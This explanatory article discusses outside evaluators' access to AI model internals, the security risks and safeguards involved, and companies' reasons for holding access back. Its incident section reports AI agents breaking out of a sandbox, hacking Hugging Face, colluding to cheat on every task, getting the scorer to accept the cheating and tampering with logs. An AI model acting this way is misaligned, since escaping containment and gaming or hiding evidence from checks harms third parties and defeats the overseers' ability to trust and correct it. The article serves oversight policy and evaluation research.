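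Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the Code. In the same forum discussion, a commenter wrote that Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue their own goals, had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable model without its filters on AI research. The discussion dates from around mid-2026, so this may have changed.

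There is less public information about Google. Charnock and colleagues mention only that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has let users choose between methods of picking tokens and adjust the settings.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation unusually detailed access to their safeguards, including several versions of the safety classifiers, descriptions of how the safeguards worked, known weaknesses and classifier scores. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

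None of these examples includes activations. An outsider can't build a probe from reasoning text, which shows what a model wrote before it answered, or from fine-tuning, which shows what further training can make it do. The classifier scores come closest to activation access because they let the institutes check which attacks the classifiers caught, much as scores from an approved probe would.

The record is probably incomplete, and a private arrangement that includes activations could exist without outsiders knowing about it. Someone who works on METR's evaluation methods wrote in the forum discussion that, apart from the models in its published evaluations, METR had made no public statement about its access. Another participant suggested two reasons for the secrecy: hackers might target an organisation known to have special access, and other organisations might ask the company providing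 it for the same terms. Some participants objected strongly, because an evaluator that can't discuss its access can't complain publicly when that access is too limited.

Some models are unavailable to most outsiders in any form. The forum post lists this first among the causes of a growing gap between what employees and outsiders can use. The post is mainly about using AI to speed up research, but one commenter pointed out that access to internals, fine-tuning and the ability to write the start of a model's reply matter much more to people who study the models.

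### Three investigators inside OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 showed how outsiders might investigate a model that the public can't use. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models broke out and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

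OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two worked for METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on August 26, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised the results the next day. About 1,200 AI agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. The agents then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

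These findings are detailed for such a short visit, and investigators with only the public API could not have made them. But OpenAI set some of the terms. It defined the period of the incident as July 7–13, according to Greenblatt, although Wijk and colleagues list the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. OpenAI could also remove material from the report before publication. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but a report that commits the investigators to a specific claim is better than one that doesn't mention redactions.

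METR has since called for broader access in investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

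Companies rarely save activations, so anyone who wants them usually has to run the model again. An investigator with permission to rerun the model on the text the agents wrote could compare activations before and after an agent started cheating, or test whether a probe would have raised an alarm. The company could keep the model and the activations on its own computers.

### Which risks does each kind of access create?

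Hurel and colleagues based their report on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. Google supported the project. The researchers rated how much each kind of access would contribute to eight security problems. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, and a "medium" rating means the access helps but isn't the main cause.

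| Problem | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental leaks | Low | High | Medium |
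| Stolen passwords or keys | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | Not rated | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They also group reading the weights with reading the activations, under "reading internals", but a company could return activations through an API and keep the weights on its server. The high rating for theft refers to copying the weights directly, which such an API would not allow. Its risk of theft would come from the slower methods, such as solving for the last layer or training an imitation.

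For jailbreaks, reading internals gets a lower rating than sending queries, because most jailbreaks need only a prompt. This suggests that a company that already sells public access to a model has accepted the largest part of the jailbreak risk, though activations could still help attackers.

### What do the safeguards protect against?

Hurel and colleagues suggest technical measures, procedures and contract terms for every problem except tampering with the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest further measures used in banking, drug regulation and other fields, such as supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts. The table compares the main options and the use of evaluators inside the company, as in the OpenAI investigation. The last column applies them to activations.

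| Safeguard | What it mainly protects against | What could still go wrong with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room or server that blocks downloads | Theft of the model, accidental leaks | Results have to leave eventually, and many small ones can add up |
| Logging and review of requests | Copying through large numbers of queries | The review may come after the data has left |
| Vetting of people and their security | Deliberate misuse, stolen passwords | A trusted person can still make a mistake |
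| Contracts | Use of the data to build a competing model, failure to delete it | The company has to discover the breach first |
| Accounts that expire automatically | Access that continues after the work ends | The evaluator may already have copied the data |
| Evaluators inside the company | Sensitive data leaving the building | The company can limit the time, scope and publication |

Blocking downloads is the most direct way to protect activations. It stops an evaluator from keeping hidden states and later turning them back into users' prompts, but the evaluator can still train a probe on the server and report how many attacks it catches. Charnock and colleagues warn that some of the technology is still awkward to use. For example, secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even its owner can't look inside, require all parties to be online at the same time.

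Logging works better against slow attacks than fast ones. Imitating a model takes millions of exchanges, which gives reviewers time to notice. But calculating the last layer's weights could take as few as nine long prompts, so a weekly review of the logs would come too late to stop it.

Logging also lets the provider see what an evaluator is testing and prepare for it. To prevent this, the EU's regulation lets the Commission make a provider turn off any logging that could track the Commission's access. Doing so removes one of the provider's main defences against theft, so the Commission also has to check its experts' security before it appoints them.

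Evaluators who work inside a company face a similar problem. They can see material that the company would never send out, but they depend on the company for access, time on site and perhaps their next invitation. A contract could reduce this dependence if it fixed the scope of the evaluation in advance and limited what the company could redact.

### Why do companies hold back?

Companies mainly worry that access would help someone copy or tamper with a product that was very expensive to develop. Hurel and colleagues list criminals, competitors and state-sponsored groups among the possible attackers. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But they argue that legal and technical safeguards from other industries can probably keep these risks low, and that companies could offer AL2 now. Their argument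 is convincing for logprobs and fine-tuning, which companies have offered before, but nobody has published comparable experience with activations from closed models.

A related reason is public safety. Bucknall and Trager worry that information from a research API could help people build dangerous models, and that even disclosing a model's size could encourage rivals to build a larger one. They suggest giving more sensitive access only to more trusted researchers, with an independent board deciding individual cases. Critics quoted by Hurel and colleagues warn that very strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

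Companies also have practical reasons to limit access. Safeguards take staff time, a long evaluation can delay a release, and research access uses computing power that could serve paying customers. The model could also change during an evaluation of 20 business days, leaving the final report out of date. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to manage each evaluation and following a common standard, so that companies and evaluators don't have to renegotiate every term each time.

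Companies may eventually need much of the same technology for their own staff. A commenter on the forum post argued that, as AI becomes more powerful, companies will want systems that stay secure even if an employee is a spy. An API that is safe to give a possibly hostile employee should also be reasonably safe to give a vetted outsider. The commenter suggested that admitting one outsider for every five employees with access could add little risk. The argument holds only if companies restrict their own employees. If employees can still read and copy activations freely, outsiders will need a separate system, and the company will have to decide whether their research justifies building one.
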